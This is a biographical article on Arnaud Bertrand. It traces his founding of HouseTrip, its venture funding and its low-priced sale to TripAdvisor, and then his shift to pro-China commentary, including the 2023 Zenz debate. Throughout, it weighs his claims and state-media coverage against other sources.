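# Arnaud Bertrand: from co-founder of HouseTrip to commentator on China

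## How did Arnaud Bertrand come to found HouseTrip, and how did it grow?

Arnaud Bertrand is a French entrepreneur and a commentator on China, geopolitics and technology. In 2009 he and Junjun Chen founded HouseTrip, an online marketplace for whole-home holiday rentals, in Lausanne, Switzerland. It was his first job after college. He ran it as chief executive until July 2014, and the travel site TripAdvisor bought it in 2016. He later started Me and Qi, a website that explains traditional Chinese medicine, and gained a wide readership on X and the newsletter platform Substack.

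### Education and the Edinburgh booking

Bertrand lived in France until he was 18, then moved to Switzerland to study at the Ecole hôtelière de Lausanne, a hotel management school, according to YoSuccess' 2016 profile *HouseTrip.com*. He met Chen there, and both received their diplomas in January 2009. In an early interview with the travel-technology site Tnooz, which PhocusWire now hosts, he described his background as Lausanne "and also" Harvard University. His time at Harvard was probably short, and nothing indicates that he earned a degree there. YoSuccess says he and Chen took a summer-school course in International Corporate Governance at Harvard in 2008. It cites no document for this, but he would have had little time for anything longer, since he was an intern in London in 2007 and graduated in Lausanne at the start of 2009.

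The idea for HouseTrip came from a trip to Scotland during the London internship. Bertrand and Chen wanted to spend Easter 2007 in an Edinburgh apartment instead of a hotel. Growth Business' *The travel start-up backed by the three biggest VCs in Europe*, based on a 2014 interview with Bertrand, reports that they found a classified ad, contacted the owner, negotiated a price, signed and faxed a contract, and then looked for a Western Union office to send the money. As hotel-school students, they knew that anyone could already book a hotel room online in minutes.

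Accounts of the trip differ in their details. Chen, in EHL Insights' *Brand building for entrepreneurs* (2018), remembered a Craigslist ad, a phone call and a bank transfer. Bertrand dated the trip to the summer of 2008 in a quotation in Breaking Travel News' *HouseTrip.com launches apartment rental service in UK market* (late 2011). That date is better supported than a later one, because it matches the year of the internship in his longer account, UK Tech News' *Housetrip* (2013). YoSuccess adds that the two also struggled to find a tenant for their place in Lausanne while they were away, and left it empty. That would explain why Bertrand told Tnooz that he knew the business both as a guest and as a host.

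Their early research suggested that the homes already existed and that booking them was the obstacle. They counted three million homes available to tourists, compared with 3.5 million hotel rooms in Europe. A home usually has several rooms, so the homes had more space, yet they got 40% fewer bookings than the hotels.

Neither founder could build a website, and between them they had about 1,000 Swiss francs. They pitched to more than 200 business angels, wealthy individuals who put their own money into new companies. "It was a very tough sell," Bertrand told Growth Business. Three angels eventually invested 50,000 francs each. The total of 150,000 francs was worth somewhat less than $150,000 at 2009 exchange rates, but Bertrand wrote in UK Tech News that the company started with about $230,000 in the bank. Friends presumably supplied much of the difference, since he counted them among the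 first investors and EHL Insights mentions classmates who also invested.

Bertrand and Chen worked from their student apartment. Chen handled money and administration, while Bertrand dealt with investors, site development and the search for homeowners. Most later profiles name only these two as founders, but a third Lausanne graduate, Dominik Suter, joined them as soon as he graduated. An autumn 2010 flyer for the University of Geneva's *venture ideas* talk lists him as co-founder and marketing director.

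### How a booking worked

Rental sites at the time mostly sold advertising space. Owners paid for a listing, then had to find guests and arrange contracts and payment themselves. In TravelDailyNews' *Free listing for holiday rentals property owners*, Bertrand estimated the listing fee at almost €300 a year. HouseTrip let owners list for free and took a share of each completed booking. At the 10% commission Bertrand quoted to Tnooz, HouseTrip was cheaper than a site charging €300 a year for owners with less than about €3,000 in annual bookings.

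A two-bedroom apartment on HouseTrip cost an average of £105 a night in late 2011, according to Breaking Travel News, or £735 for a week. The guest sent a booking request with a credit card, and the host had 36 hours to accept or decline. If the host accepted, HouseTrip charged the card £735, kept £73.50 and passed on £661.50 to the host, but if the host declined, the guest paid nothing.

The fee had changed by 2016, when, according to YoSuccess, HouseTrip was adding a service fee of 10% to 20% to the host's price. A host who asked £735 for the same week would now receive all of it, and the guest would pay between £808.50 and £882. HouseTrip also held the money longer than Bertrand's first description implies. startup.ch's *HouseTrip SA*, an entry in a Swiss directory of start-ups from when the site had 92,000 listings, states that hosts were paid only once the stay had begun; YoSuccess puts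 the transfer at two days after check-in. The delay gave guests some protection if a home did not match its photographs, which mattered to people who had been wiring deposits to strangers.

The first site had some features that HouseTrip left out of its later pitch. Hosts could auction dates in demand, such as the week of a local festival, answer questions on a "Wall", and join groups to reach, say, business travellers. The site also accepted guestrooms and bed-and-breakfasts, which HouseTrip later dropped.

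### The launch date

The University of Geneva and startup.ch both date the company's founding to June 2009 and its website to January 2010. Bertrand also gave January 2010 in UK Tech News and said the site launched about six months after the first investment, which is consistent with those dates.

The Tnooz interview is harder to reconcile with this timeline. In it, Bertrand said that the site had gone live three weeks earlier. PhocusWire's page has two versions of the text, and in one he is excited about the launch "in the last few weeks" of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which opened to the public in June 2009. Taken literally, the remark would mean that HouseTrip went online in the same month its founders set up the company, before they had spent the angel investors' money on building the site.

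Tnooz was not yet running in June 2009. Schaal (2009), one of the three journalists behind it, was still telling readers what to expect from it on 20 September. The HouseTrip interview was the third in a series, and May (2009) lists what looks like another instalment in *The Week in Travel Tech* for early October. The second version of the text also changes "in the last few weeks" to "in recent months", as an editor might if an interview had waited a while for publication. Bertrand may therefore have been talking about an early version of the site in the second half of 2009. He may also have spoken in early 2010, when the series was still running, and been imprecise about Bing. January 2010 remains the best date for the actual launch, since it is based on his own account and a flyer printed that year.

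### Venture capital

The Geneva flyer reports that HouseTrip had nearly 7,000 properties and forecasts revenue of 2.5 million francs for 2010. That figure is almost certainly the total that guests paid, most of which went to the hosts, and YoSuccess describes the same sum as gross bookings. EU-Startups put the nights booked in 2010 at a little over 50,000. For a 10% commission to produce 2.5 million francs, each night would have had to cost about 500 francs. If the figure was gross bookings, HouseTrip's share would have been around 250,000 francs, too little to pay for developers, support staff and advertising in several countries.

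The founders turned to venture capital, in which professional investors buy new shares in a young company, accepting a high risk of loss for a chance of a large gain. The company has no loan to repay, but its founders own a smaller part of it after each funding round and usually share the board with the investors. Because many companies in a fund fail, the few successes have to pay for the rest, so investors tend to prefer fast growth to early profit. According to Startupticker's *HouseTrip raises CHF 15m in a Series B financing*, this suited a company like HouseTrip because numerous competitors offered exactly the same service and the one that grew fastest would win.

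Index Ventures invested first, putting $2.7 million into HouseTrip's Series A round in April 2011. Neil Rimer of Index also told Bertrand that he would have to open an office outside Switzerland to succeed. Bertrand thought only Berlin and London had enough software developers, and Index had an office in London, so HouseTrip took a small space in Soho in February 2011. It remained a Swiss company. In November 2011, it announced a Series B round of about $17 million. Balderton Capital led the round, and Index bought enough new shares to maintain its percentage stake. Tim Bunting of Balderton joined Rimer and the two founders on the board, according to EU-Startups' *Short interview with Arnaud Bertrand (CEO, HouseTrip)* (2011).

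By then the site had 55,000 apartments and the company had 70 employees. Vator's *Europe's Airbnb Housetrip.com raises $16.9M* (2011) reported that revenue had risen 1,000% in a year. That figure came from the company and was so high largely because revenue in 2010 was small. PhocusWire's *HouseTrip wins major $16.9 million second investment round, switches focus* pointed out that 55,000 apartments was just over half the number that Bertrand, when Index invested, had predicted for the end of 2011.

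The largest round followed in October 2012, when Accel Partners led a $40 million Series C. Index and Balderton invested again, so Bertrand advertised HouseTrip as the only company backed by Europe's three largest venture capital firms. The three rounds raised $59.7 million in total. HouseTrip listed 130,000 properties and expected to pass three million booked nights by the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *HouseTrip holiday rental site secures $40m series C* (2012). It had more than 150 staff in January 2013 and about 300,000 listings in 2014.

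The company's value is less clear. Startupticker's *Housetrip's valuation is close to 1 billion* is a Swiss press review of one of his interviews. The data firm Dealroom estimated €145–218 million for October 2012, according to ONE's *HouseTrip* page. The lower range is much easier to believe, because $40 million would then have bought roughly a seventh to a fifth of the company, an ordinary stake for a venture round, rather than the 3% or 4% it would have bought at a billion.

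### Whole homes, families and the law

HouseTrip's pitch changed as it grew. At first, it set itself apart from listing sites such as HomeAway by offering online booking. PhocusWire noted that Bertrand began to present it as an alternative to hotels when it raised its Series B. By then he was also distinguishing HouseTrip from companies that offered a spare room in somebody's flat, because its guests had the whole place to themselves.

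By 2014 HouseTrip had come to focus on families, who brought in 70% of revenue. Bertrand told Growth Business that parents of two boys, for example, want to know whether the boys will have to share a bed, and that no other site told them. This was a modest feature that a rival could have copied.

Renting out whole homes also exposed HouseTrip to the complaint that short lets take housing away from residents, which New York's authorities were then making against Airbnb. Bertrand agreed that owners sometimes let homes to tourists, who paid more, when long-term tenants could have lived there, and he was "completely fine" with a law that kept such homes off the short-let market. He objected to rules that also covered homes no long-term tenant could have rented. For example, someone who works in Paris for three months a year and keeps a small flat there cannot let it on a long lease, so a ban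 on short lets would leave it empty for the other nine months. He argued that homes like this were a big enough market for HouseTrip.

The argument works for the Paris flat, but it may not apply to much of HouseTrip's stock. VentureBeat, reporting on the Series C, wrote that many Airbnb hosts listed their main residence, while HouseTrip went after properties that were consistently available to rent. Those are the homes most likely to have had a long-term tenant otherwise. One host, whom the company held up as a success in late 2011, had taken more than £670,000 in bookings since February of that year, an amount unlikely to have come from one spare flat. Bertrand did not say how many listings would have survived the law he said he could accept.

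### Airbnb

VentureBeat introduced HouseTrip as "a British clone of Airbnb". In the same month, Skift (2012) profiled Bertrand, then 27, as the man pushing Airbnb into second place in Europe. Bertrand argued that HouseTrip would stay ahead because Europe was the world's largest market for holiday rentals and 60% of Europeans travelled within it. Sonali De Rycker, the Accel partner, pointed to network effects, in which more bookings attract more hosts, whose homes then attract more guests. Such effects help whichever site is larger, and HouseTrip could not count on staying larger than Airbnb in Europe.

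HouseTrip's weak point was its reliance on Google advertising to find guests. It bid against other advertisers for keywords, so that its advertisement appeared when somebody searched for, say, an apartment in Rome. Bertrand told EHL Insights in 2018 that the company had at one stage spent "north of 40 or even 60 million dollars a year" on them. The upper figure equals everything HouseTrip raised in its three venture rounds, so the advertising had to cover its own cost through bookings. For a time it did, with $60 million of spending bringing in about $90 million. Then richer competitors bid up the keywords and more travellers went straight to Airbnb, until the same spending brought in only $50 million. Bertrand gave these round numbers from memory and did not say when the advertising began to lose money. Chen said of paid marketing that "it works and we became addicted to it", and called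 this reliance probably their biggest mistake.

In the spring of 2014, Growth Business described HouseTrip as a company that could break even the next day if its founders were willing to slow down, which they were not. That April, Airbnb raised $500 million, more than eight times as much as HouseTrip had ever raised from venture capital firms.

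## Why did he leave HouseTrip, and what did he do next?

Bertrand stepped down as chief executive in the summer of 2014 and left HouseTrip that September, as the company was cutting about a third of its staff. He blamed exhaustion, while the trade press pointed to competition from Airbnb. TripAdvisor bought HouseTrip in April 2016, and its accounts suggest it paid very little.

### The changes of 2014

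In April 2014 HouseTrip removed private rooms from its site, allowing only entire homes. The rooms made up about 5% of its listings, according to PhocusWire's *HouseTrip axes private rooms from portfolio*, and the company did not expect to miss them. It wanted to focus on couples and families. A company official told PhocusWire that shared spaces had "muddied the waters", and that many guests liked getting tips from an owner but wanted the apartment to themselves once they had the key.

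HouseTrip denied that it had dropped rooms in response to the regulators who were then pursuing Airbnb. The denial is believable, because a company worried about regulation would have had more reason to keep the rooms. The complaint that short lets take housing away from residents applies mainly to whole homes, which HouseTrip kept, and France had just passed a law allowing homeowners to rent out rooms without asking the local authorities.

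Two months later George Hadjigeorgiou, the chief operating officer, replaced Bertrand as chief executive, and Bertrand became president. *HouseTrip founder hands over the reins, stays on as president* (Fox, 2014) reported the change on 17 June, so the handover may have taken a few weeks if Bertrand kept the title of chief executive until July. HouseTrip had just launched its first television campaign, in France, which could reach travellers without the company paying Google for every click.

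Bertrand was president for about three months. The founders had been unwilling to slow down that spring, but in September HouseTrip announced that it would concentrate on family rentals in Europe instead of covering as many regions as possible, and expected to cut jobs. Zaid Al-Qassab, the marketing chief, confirmed that Bertrand and Chen had decided to leave but would not say how many others would go. PhocusWire's *HouseTrip founders quit amid restructuring and staff redundancies* put the number at about 60 out of 180.

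### Exhaustion and competition

In early 2015, Bertrand told the New York Times, in a remark Startupticker later quoted, that he had given up the chief executive's job because he and Chen were "simply completely burned out" after six years of 90-hour weeks. When Startupticker asked how HouseTrip had done since, he said it was not his place to comment and praised Hadjigeorgiou's team.

Looking back in 2016, the trade publication PhocusWire called his departure a sign that HouseTrip had not grown as quickly as Airbnb or Onefinestay, a London company that let upmarket homes.

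Both explanations are probably right. Burnout could explain why two founders left, but not why HouseTrip laid off a third of its staff and retreated to one continent. HouseTrip's own figures suggest that growth had fallen short. In 2012 it expected to pass three million booked nights by the end of that year, and in September 2014 it expected to book more than three million in 2014 alone. But in 2015 Startupticker put the total since launch at seven million. If HouseTrip had met both forecasts, that would leave less than a million nights for 2013 and the part of 2015 that had passed. Unless the total was out of date, HouseTrip almost certainly missed at least one forecast.

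Public sources don't show whether the board asked Bertrand to step aside. In a September 2014 statement, HouseTrip said only that its core investors still fully supported the company.

### The 2015 essay

In spring 2015 Bertrand published an essay, "Three things all first-time entrepreneurs should know", on the business site Hot Topics. A start-up blogger who listed its lessons in *3 things all first time entrepreneurs should know* (2015) found them more profound and more painful than the usual advice about money and markets.

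His first lesson was that building a good business depends above all on hiring and managing people. He had learned this at HouseTrip, his first job, as the company grew to more than 150 staff.

He also warned that a differentiated product is "far from being enough to capture your market". HouseTrip's online booking had set it apart from older listing sites, but Airbnb offered it too.

The last lesson was that founding a company and making it succeed means winning "a whole lot of fights against yourself". This fits the exhaustion he had described a few months earlier. He did not blame Airbnb in any of the three lessons.

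Bertrand gave more practical advice in 2018, when Stuart Pallister interviewed him and Chen for their old hotel school. He recommended spending nothing on marketing and relying on journalists and word of mouth. In a talk there the year before, he had told students to make "a great product that people love", even if it took several years, and not to push for revenue. HouseTrip would have struggled to follow this advice after 2011, because its venture investors were paying for fast growth. A founder who wants to build a brand slowly probably has to raise less money or raise it from people other than venture investors.

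He also told Pallister that he had written a 600-page book about the lessons of HouseTrip, "especially all the mistakes we made which were many". He had written it more for himself than for publication.

### The sale to TripAdvisor

TripAdvisor did not disclose what it paid for HouseTrip in April 2016. PhocusWire reported that HouseTrip had by then raised almost $60 million and had about 130,000 properties on its site. That was the same number as when Accel invested in October 2012. Hosts had listed about 300,000 homes over the site's seven years, so the 320,000 properties HouseTrip claimed to offer in June 2014 may have included many that were no longer available.

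TripAdvisor already had almost 800,000 holiday rentals on sites such as FlipKey and Holiday Lettings. It kept the HouseTrip brand and planned to show HouseTrip's homes on its other rental sites. According to Startupticker's *TripAdvisor buys HouseTrip*, it mainly wanted more homes in popular cities. The company it bought was HouseTrip AG, which was still domiciled in Switzerland, according to Legal Monitor's *Bär & Karrer Advises TripAdvisor on the Acquisition of HouseTrip* (2016), although the trade press called HouseTrip British.

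Tech.eu's *Tripadvisor acquires holiday rental website HouseTrip for an undisclosed sum* offered "a wild guess" that the sale was not the greatest exit for any of the investors. It noted that AccorHotels had bought Onefinestay for $169 million only weeks before. Buyers were evidently willing to pay well for a company that rented out whole homes, so a weak market for such companies cannot have been HouseTrip's main problem.

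TripAdvisor's accounts support the guess. The company bought three businesses in the first nine months of 2016 for a combined $27 million, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2016), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator. They were HouseTrip, the French restaurant-week organiser Tous Au Restaurant and the mapping company Citymaps. Even if the other two had cost nothing, HouseTrip would have sold for less than half of what investors had put into it.

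The actual price was probably much lower. TripAdvisor bought one of the three companies in each quarter, and it reported its spending on acquisitions after subtracting the cash that the companies already held. TripAdvisor's accounts for the first quarter of 2016 show no net spending. TripAdvisor's accounts for the first half show a net gain of $1 million, and by the end of September the total was a net cost of $23 million. Subtracting each total from the next gives a figure for each quarter:

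| Quarter of 2016 | Company bought | Net cash spent or gained |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Tous Au Restaurant | about zero |
| April to June | HouseTrip | $1 million gained |
| July to September | Citymaps | $24 million spent |

In the quarter when TripAdvisor bought HouseTrip, it gained more cash from the company's bank accounts than it paid out. HouseTrip and the two other companies TripAdvisor acquired held only $3 million in cash between them, so HouseTrip's shareholders probably received no more than two or three million dollars up front. They may have received a little more later, because TripAdvisor held back $2 million in payments across the three deals. The figures are rounded, and a refund from an earlier acquisition could have distorted them.

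TripAdvisor's goodwill figures also suggest a low price. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the estimated value of its assets minus its debts. The three deals produced $13 million of goodwill, and TripAdvisor assigned only $3 million of it to the division that included holiday rentals and restaurants.

The price does not include the debts that TripAdvisor took on. The three companies owed $8 million more than they owned, not counting brands, technology and similar assets. Some of this was probably money that HouseTrip had collected from guests and still owed to hosts. Even so, a price of a few million dollars would be a tiny fraction of Dealroom's 2012 valuation of HouseTrip, €145–218 million.

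Bertrand still held a stake in 2015, but what he received for it is not public. Venture investors often have the right to recover their money before founders receive anything. If HouseTrip's investors had that right, the sale may have brought him little or nothing.

His profiles mention the sale only briefly. For example, his American Affairs author page, *Arnaud Bertrand*, calls him an entrepreneur who "founded HouseTrip (sold to TripAdvisor)". This is accurate, but a reader could easily think he built the company up and then sold it. Hadjigeorgiou was in charge of HouseTrip when it was sold, and Bertrand was at most one of several shareholders who sold.

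Bertrand himself made this less clear in the 2018 interview. "We sold at the right time," he told Pallister, adding that the team had numbered more than 200 "by the time we sold the company". HouseTrip had about 180 staff before the 2014 layoffs and perhaps 120 after them, so he was probably remembering an earlier peak. He may still have been right about the timing, since a later sale could have brought in even less. He was also proud that the site was still running about ten years after he and Chen started it.

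### Virtual reality, software and angel investing

By 2015 Bertrand was living in Shanghai and planning another company with Chen, preferably in virtual reality. He told Startupticker that they were studying everything from 3D modelling to artificial intelligence before choosing what to build.

They chose dating, and by 2018 they had set up LovInVR, a virtual-reality dating company. Bertrand described its potential as "absolutely enormous" and intended to follow his own advice and spend nothing on marketing. That would have made it hard to attract users, and a dating service is of little use until many people have joined. Few people owned a virtual-reality headset in 2018, which made it harder still. There is little record of LovInVR after that, and Bertrand does not mention it in his later profiles, so it probably never became a lasting business.

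At some point he also learned to program. In a profile copied in *法国企业家阿尔诺·贝特朗 中国模式适合人民的福祉*, a post on the Chinese-language blog site Wenxuecity, he calls himself a self-taught full-stack developer, someone who can build both the pages visitors see and the software and databases behind them. Neither he nor Chen could do this in 2009. His claim is plausible, given that he spent 2015 studying technology.

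In the same profile Bertrand calls himself "a small time business angel" and lists four companies:

- Deliveroo, which delivers restaurant meals
- Ubisim, which makes virtual-reality training for nurses
- TutorFair, which matches pupils with tutors
- UpMySport, a booking site for sports coaching

He is also the only source for these investments. He does not give dates or amounts, which matter most for Deliveroo, because an early stake could have multiplied in value before the company listed in London in 2021.

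### Me and Qi

Bertrand's next venture with Chen was Me & Qi, the website on traditional Chinese medicine. In this tradition, qi is the vital energy that flows through the body and keeps it healthy. In *Our Story*, the founders trace their interest to eight years in mainland China and say they later studied at the Kuala Lumpur Academy of Traditional Chinese Medicine. They also write of the tradition's "profound healing power", so the site promotes Chinese medicine as well as explaining it. Their experience persuaded them, but it cannot show that the treatments work for other people.

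Me and Qi probably launched between 2018 and 2023. LovInVR was still the founders' new company in 2018, so Me and Qi probably came later. Bertrand was already calling himself the site's founder while he lived in China, and his eight years there, which began in 2014 or 2015, would have ended in 2022 or 2023. The site's business model is unclear, and unlike HouseTrip, it has no known venture investors.

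In the version of his X profile preserved in upcarta's *Arnaud Bertrand*, Bertrand introduces himself first as the founder of Me and Qi, "the website that explains Chinese Medicine". He then writes that he tweets "mostly about China, a country in which I live and that I love".

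## How did he become a widely followed commentator on China?

Bertrand turned from business to commentary sometime between 2018 and early 2022. A Twitter thread about the war in Ukraine brought him a large audience, and Chinese state media began featuring him after he debated the researcher Adrian Zenz in April 2023. By July 2026 he had more than 400,000 followers on X (formerly Twitter).

### From start-ups to China

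In 2018 Bertrand was still giving interviews about HouseTrip, marketing and virtual reality. In a profile from his time living in China, he said that he tweeted "mostly about China", so it had become his main subject before he moved to Malaysia, where he was living by June 2023, though no single post marks the change.

He explained his reasons that summer in an interview with Xinhua, China's state news agency. He had lived in China for seven years (his later profiles say eight) and travelled widely there. He saw it as "his duty" to describe what he had seen, and thought it "totally unfair" to view the country only negatively. He also worried that if nobody spoke up for China, doing so would become harder and harder.

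By 2026, Bertrand was arguing that both friends and adversaries of China needed to understand the country. He made this argument in Zhang's *Xi's book gets thoughtful review from French writer* (2026), an interview for the state newspaper China Daily.

### The Ukraine thread

Bertrand's first post known to have spread widely was about the war in Ukraine, not China. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Bertrand (2022) wrote that the most fascinating thing about the war was "the sheer number of top strategic thinkers" who had seen it coming. He collected their warnings, "from Kissinger to Mearsheimer". John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, had said in 2015 that the West was leading Ukraine "down the primrose path" and that Ukraine would end up wrecked. Bertrand also quoted Pat Buchanan, a conservative American politician, from as early as 1999.

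The podcaster MartyrMade called Bertrand's thread a "must read thread" the next day, according to upcarta, and Zuby (2022), a rapper and podcaster, thanked him for it on 4 March. A Nigerian news site covered it a day later. The thread was probably better known than Bertrand himself that September, when the Australian writer Caitlin Johnstone (2022) described it as "extremely viral" in *It's Not Okay For Grown Adults To Say The Ukraine Invasion Was "Unprovoked"* but introduced him as "a guy named Arnaud Bertrand".

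The thread is good evidence that experts had long seen a danger in NATO's expansion. It is weaker evidence about what caused the war, because Bertrand collected only people whose warnings appeared to have come true. The Nigerian site's list also includes the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin, at number 19, for a 1997 book that treated an independent Ukraine as itself a danger to Russia. That view suggests a motive for war that would have remained even if NATO had stayed away.

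### How he works

Bertrand still works much as he did in that thread. He takes a speech, document or article by someone his critics would find hard to dismiss, quotes or summarises it, and explains what he thinks it reveals.

His mid-2026 Substack post "America's Chief Warmonger Says the U.S. is 'Checkmated' by Iran" is typical. It discusses an article in The Atlantic by Robert Kagan, a prominent advocate of American military power. Bertrand first calls the article extraordinary, given who wrote it and where it appeared. He then lists Kagan's credentials, starting with the Project for the New American Century, a think tank that Kagan co-founded and that Bertrand considers probably the most imperialist of all. These credentials make it surprising that Kagan would write that the United States faced "total defeat" in Iran, because he had every reason not to. A reader might shrug at the same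 claim from Bertrand himself. The next day Bertrand published a similar post about Max Boot, another longtime hawk.

He treats Chinese documents in a similar way. In another post from the same period, he introduced a text from China's spy agency as perhaps the most authoritative account of how Beijing sees its relationship with Washington. He also looked online for a thoughtful English review of a volume of Xi Jinping's speeches and writings, because he "simply wanted to know what was in the book", and then reviewed it himself. Few Western readers would open such texts, so he does his audience a service by reading them, though his audience sees only the documents and passages he selects.

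Kagan's admission is also limited support for Bertrand's other views about American power, since Kagan can believe that a war with Iran went badly without agreeing with any of them.

Bertrand told Zhang that people should be able to explain an idea in a way its holder would recognise as accurate before they criticise it, and that the West should apply this rule to China. It is a good rule, but he does not seem to apply it evenly. Kagan would hardly accept "America's Chief Warmonger" as an accurate description of himself, and Bertrand has called an American technology initiative "The Pax Silica Con".

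### The debate with Adrian Zenz

On 5 April 2023 Bertrand tried the same method in front of an audience. The Intercollegiate Studies Institute, a conservative American educational organisation, had invited him to debate Zenz in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The motion, in the institute's *Resolved, That the Chinese System is better than the American/European System*, was about which system better provided "stability, prosperity, and freedom". Because the motion covered Europe too, Bertrand could use figures from France as well as the United States.

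The speakers had very different backgrounds. Zenz has a doctorate in social anthropology from the University of Cambridge and is director in China studies at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. He is known for analysing leaked Chinese government documents about the mass internment of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. *Stability, prosperity, and freedom*, an announcement by the Abigail Adams Institute, which co-sponsored the event, notes that the US government banned goods made with Xinjiang cotton after he published research on forced labour. Its entry for Bertrand lists HouseTrip, Me & Qi and an honorary professorship at his old hotel school.

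In *The best system for China*, an edited text of his speech that People's Daily Online published in June 2023, Bertrand began by arguing that China's model "applies uniquely and only to China" and rejecting the idea that the better system would take over the world. He cited three Americans who had said in some form that China does not try to impose its system on other countries: Paul Heer, a former US intelligence officer for East Asia; Stephen Walt, a Harvard professor of international relations; and Henry Kissinger. This let Bertrand ask only which system served its own people better, without having to persuade Americans that they would be better off under one-party rule.

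Most of his speech was about freedom. He argued that people in the West now think only of individual freedom and forget that "poverty is the antithesis of freedom". He said China had achieved the largest and fastest reduction in poverty in history, and that nobody could seriously claim its people had been freer when they were poor. In the United States, by contrast, 6.2% of the population lived in deep poverty in 2021 and a quarter of adults had trouble affording food in 2022, while in France 14% lived below the poverty line.

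He is right that a very poor person has few real choices, but his figures use different standards. Deep poverty in the United States means a household income below half the national poverty threshold, which is still far above the income at which China counts someone as extremely poor. The figures show that the United States has not ended poverty by its own standard, but they don't show that more Americans than Chinese are poor.

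Bertrand then cited Franklin Roosevelt, who in 1941 named "freedom from want" and "freedom from fear" among four essential freedoms. To argue that China offered freedom from fear, Bertrand said that a person was 70 times more likely to suffer a violent crime in the United States than in China, and that he had never witnessed a crime in his seven years there. He gave no source for the ratio in the published speech, and countries define and record violent crime differently. He also left out Roosevelt's other two freedoms, speech and worship, on which China's record is much harder to defend.

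His last argument about freedom concerned national independence, which Charles de Gaulle had described as the precondition for every other freedom. Bertrand called China "unarguably the freest country in the world" by that measure, because it was nobody's vassal and had no military alliances. But China has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. A government can also be free of foreign control while leaving its citizens very little freedom, so the argument gives the motion little support.

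On stability, he cited a 13-year Harvard study in which 93% of Chinese respondents were satisfied with the central government. He compared this with the 20% of Americans who trusted theirs and the 28% of French people who trusted their public institutions. Satisfaction is not the same as trust, and people may answer more carefully in a country that punishes dissent, but the gap is large enough that these differences may not explain all of it.

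He conceded that the average Chinese citizen was still less prosperous than the average Westerner. But he argued that China's approach was more likely to bring lasting prosperity, because the country had spent about $2 trillion fighting poverty, roughly what he said the United States had spent on its wars after September 11.

Zenz's side of the exchange is harder to reconstruct from the press. The only detailed report, Zhou's *China's system finds support in debate* (2023) in China Daily, covers his case in two sentences. He argued that China owed its economic success to its smart and hard-working people, not its political system, and he accused China of violating human rights in Xinjiang.

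Bertrand replied that Indians were just as smart and hard-working and had a Western-style democracy, yet poverty remained widespread in India. This is a fair answer to the claim that hard work is enough, but it does not show that one-party rule made the difference. Zenz could have pointed to Taiwan, where people of largely Chinese descent are richer and live in a democracy.

On Xinjiang, Bertrand said that the accusations were untrue and that the American ban on the region's exports only hurt Uyghurs. He added that no Muslim-majority country had backed the West's claims, and that the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim-majority states, had commended China's care for its Muslim citizens. His claim about Muslim-majority countries was wrong, or at least too sweeping, because Turkey and Albania had joined a statement of concern about Xinjiang that France read at the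 United Nations in October 2021.

### Who won?

Bertrand may well have won the debate, but the evidence is thin. CGTN's *French entrepreneur prevails in debate hailing China's system* reported that "offline voting", presumably a vote in the room, had shown a clear victory for him. A Xinhua commentary of 21 June, which the blogger 风萧萧_Frank (2023) reposted as *Wins debate comparing Chinese and American systems*, reported the same. Neither outlet said how many people voted or what the count was, and their accounts are so alike that they probably share a source. China Daily's two reports on the debate, in May and June, mentioned no vote.

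State media were careless about other details. China Daily and Xinhua called the event an online debate, probably because most people saw it on YouTube, but it took place at a hotel in Cambridge. CGTN said it lasted 150 minutes. The organisers had scheduled a one-hour reception followed by a 90-minute debate, so CGTN may have included the reception. Zhou attributed Walt's remark to "Stephen Ward", an ethics professor in Canada.

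Xinhua and CGTN also complained that Zenz attacked China instead of defending the American system. If accurate, this is a reasonable criticism in a debate about which system is better. But the motion claimed that China's system was better at providing freedom, so evidence of repression in China was relevant.

Most of the YouTube comments on the video praised Bertrand, according to Chinese state media. The video had more than 1,000 comments by mid-May and nearly 1,200 by late June. The comments came from people who chose to watch and respond, so they can't replace the missing vote count.

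### Chinese state media

The first of these reports appeared about six weeks after the debate, and several more followed in June. People's Daily Online published Bertrand's speech on 13 June, and the Guyana Chronicle later reprinted it. China Daily's *French entrepreneur defends Chinese modernization* (2023) appeared on 14 June. The Xinhua commentary came next, and Xinhua published an interview with him in July. Xinhua explained the appeal fairly openly, saying that a "relatively unknown" Frenchman had used Western sources and his own experience to beat a scholar it called anti-China.

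Chinese media remained interested in him. In July 2026, China Daily interviewed him about his review of Xi's book. On 7 December 2026, People's Daily Online published *Pour Arnaud Bertrand, commentateur français, le Xinjiang est l'endroit sur lequel on…* (2026), which summarised his essay on Xinjiang for French readers more than three months after he published the essay.

There is no known evidence that the Chinese state pays Bertrand or that he works for it. Coverage in Chinese media does not show it, since editors there have reason to quote a foreigner who defends China's system. China Daily calls him "independent", but this is weak evidence because the Chinese state owns the newspaper. Bertrand has addressed only part of the question, writing in *The most lied-about place on earth* (2026) that he had wanted to travel through Xinjiang "entirely freely on my own terms" and not on a government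 tour.

### Podcasts

Bertrand has also reached audiences through podcasts and YouTube interviews. *230. China with Arnaud Bertrand*, an episode of The Bitcoin Standard Podcast, covered whether China was committing genocide, whether it exploited poor countries and whether it was capitalist or communist. The programme's stated purpose was to discuss "what western media gets wrong about China", so he had a sympathetic host.

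The YouTube channel Neutrality Studies released the second part of a long interview with Bertrand in February 2025. According to the video description, preserved on Wenxuecity, it covered how China leaves much of its public finance to local governments, which then compete with one another, while the European Union centralises. The channel introduced him as one of the best political analysts on X. In interviews like this he could explain his views at greater length than in a post, but he faced less challenge than he had from Zenz.

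### Followers and paying readers

Bertrand had over 100,000 Twitter followers in June 2023, according to Xinhua, and more than 400,000 in July 2026, according to Zhang. Most of this growth came after the debate, but the debate may not have caused it, because he was also regularly posting long analyses throughout this period.

His Substack is newer. In mid-2026 Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed it as about a year old, with "thousands of paid subscribers" and 64 issues, or a little more than one a week. Some posts are free, and others, including the Xinjiang essay, are for paying subscribers only. Of five recent posts on Reletter, the two free ones had 261 and 383 likes, and the three paid ones had between 78 and 248. This is consistent with free posts attracting readers, a small share of whom later pay, although the two posts with the fewest likes were also the newest and had had less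 time to collect them.

Paying readers numbering 4,000 would equal only 1% of his followers on X, but at $5 a month they would pay $240,000 a year before Substack's cut. Commentary has probably become a real business for Bertrand, one that needs no venture capital or Google advertising.

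## What does he argue about China, geopolitics and technology, and how do others answer?

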